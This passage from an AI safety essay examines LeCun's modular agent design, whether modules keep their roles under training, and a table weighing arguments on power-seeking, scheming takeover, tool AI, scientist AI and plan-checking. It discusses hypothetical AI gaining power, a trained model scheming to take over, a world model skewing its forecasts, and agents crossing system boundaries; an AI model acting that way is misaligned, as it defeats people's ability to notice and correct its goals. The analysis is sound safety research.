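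LeCun's paper doesn't say that developers should train the whole system end to end. As the summary's writer notes in the comments, however, the design allows a training signal to pass from the cost module back into the world model, and the configurator could hardly learn to adjust the other modules without some training alongside them. To keep the modules in their roles, developers could train the world model only on the accuracy of its forecasts and freeze it before training anything else. They could also occasionally send the van over the bridge and time the trip to check the forecast. Both precautions have drawbacks, and developers can't use the second when the untried action might be disastrous.

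Commenters on the summary disagree about how far the modules would drift. One is moderately optimistic that designers can tailor a network so narrowly to modelling the world that it does nothing else. Another, responding to a similar hope, says that every module has to optimise something to do its job. The van example suggests that both could be right, depending on what signal reaches the world model. The world model learned to overstate the time after one round of training on results, although no planner had formed inside it. Training it only to forecast accurately would never have taught it to do that.

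Perfect separation also wouldn't make the agent safe. LeCun's actor selects actions by their predicted costs, so the argument about gaining power fully applies to it. Separate modules would give people a better chance of noticing a plan to gain power and correcting the goal behind it, provided someone checks the plans and the modules still perform their labeled functions.

The table sets out what each argument requires and how well the evidence supports it.

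| Argument | Premise about predictor and planner | Present support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Almost any goal can go with high intelligence | Roles only: one such agent is possible for each goal | Strong for what is possible; no evidence about what training produces |
| Many goals favour gaining power | Roles only: the agent selects well by consequences | Proofs for optimal agents in certain environments; weaker where gaining power is costly |
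| A trained model will scheme to take over | Roles only, plus a goal that lasts across tasks | Disputed, because training may not produce such a goal |
| Tool AI | Parts, built in: people can leave out execution, and nothing selects reports by their effect on the reader | Leaving out execution is easy, but so is adding it back; explaining complex plans safely is unsolved |
| Scientist AI | Parts, built in: training gives the predictor no stake in outcomes | A mathematical bound that depends on unmeasured quantities |
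| Checking plans | Parts, built in: the checker has its own adequate world model | Good where reliable models exist; poor for plans that depend on how people react |
| Replacing a trained network's goal | Parts, to be found: the network searches for a target stored in an accessible place | Weak; researchers have changed a network's plans but not clearly its goal |
| Services and assembled agents | Parts, built in: the boundaries between systems hold | Common in human organisations; AI agents have crossed such boundaries |
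| LeCun's modules | Parts, built in: each module keeps its role during training | Plausible if developers train the modules separately; doubtful with end-to-end training |
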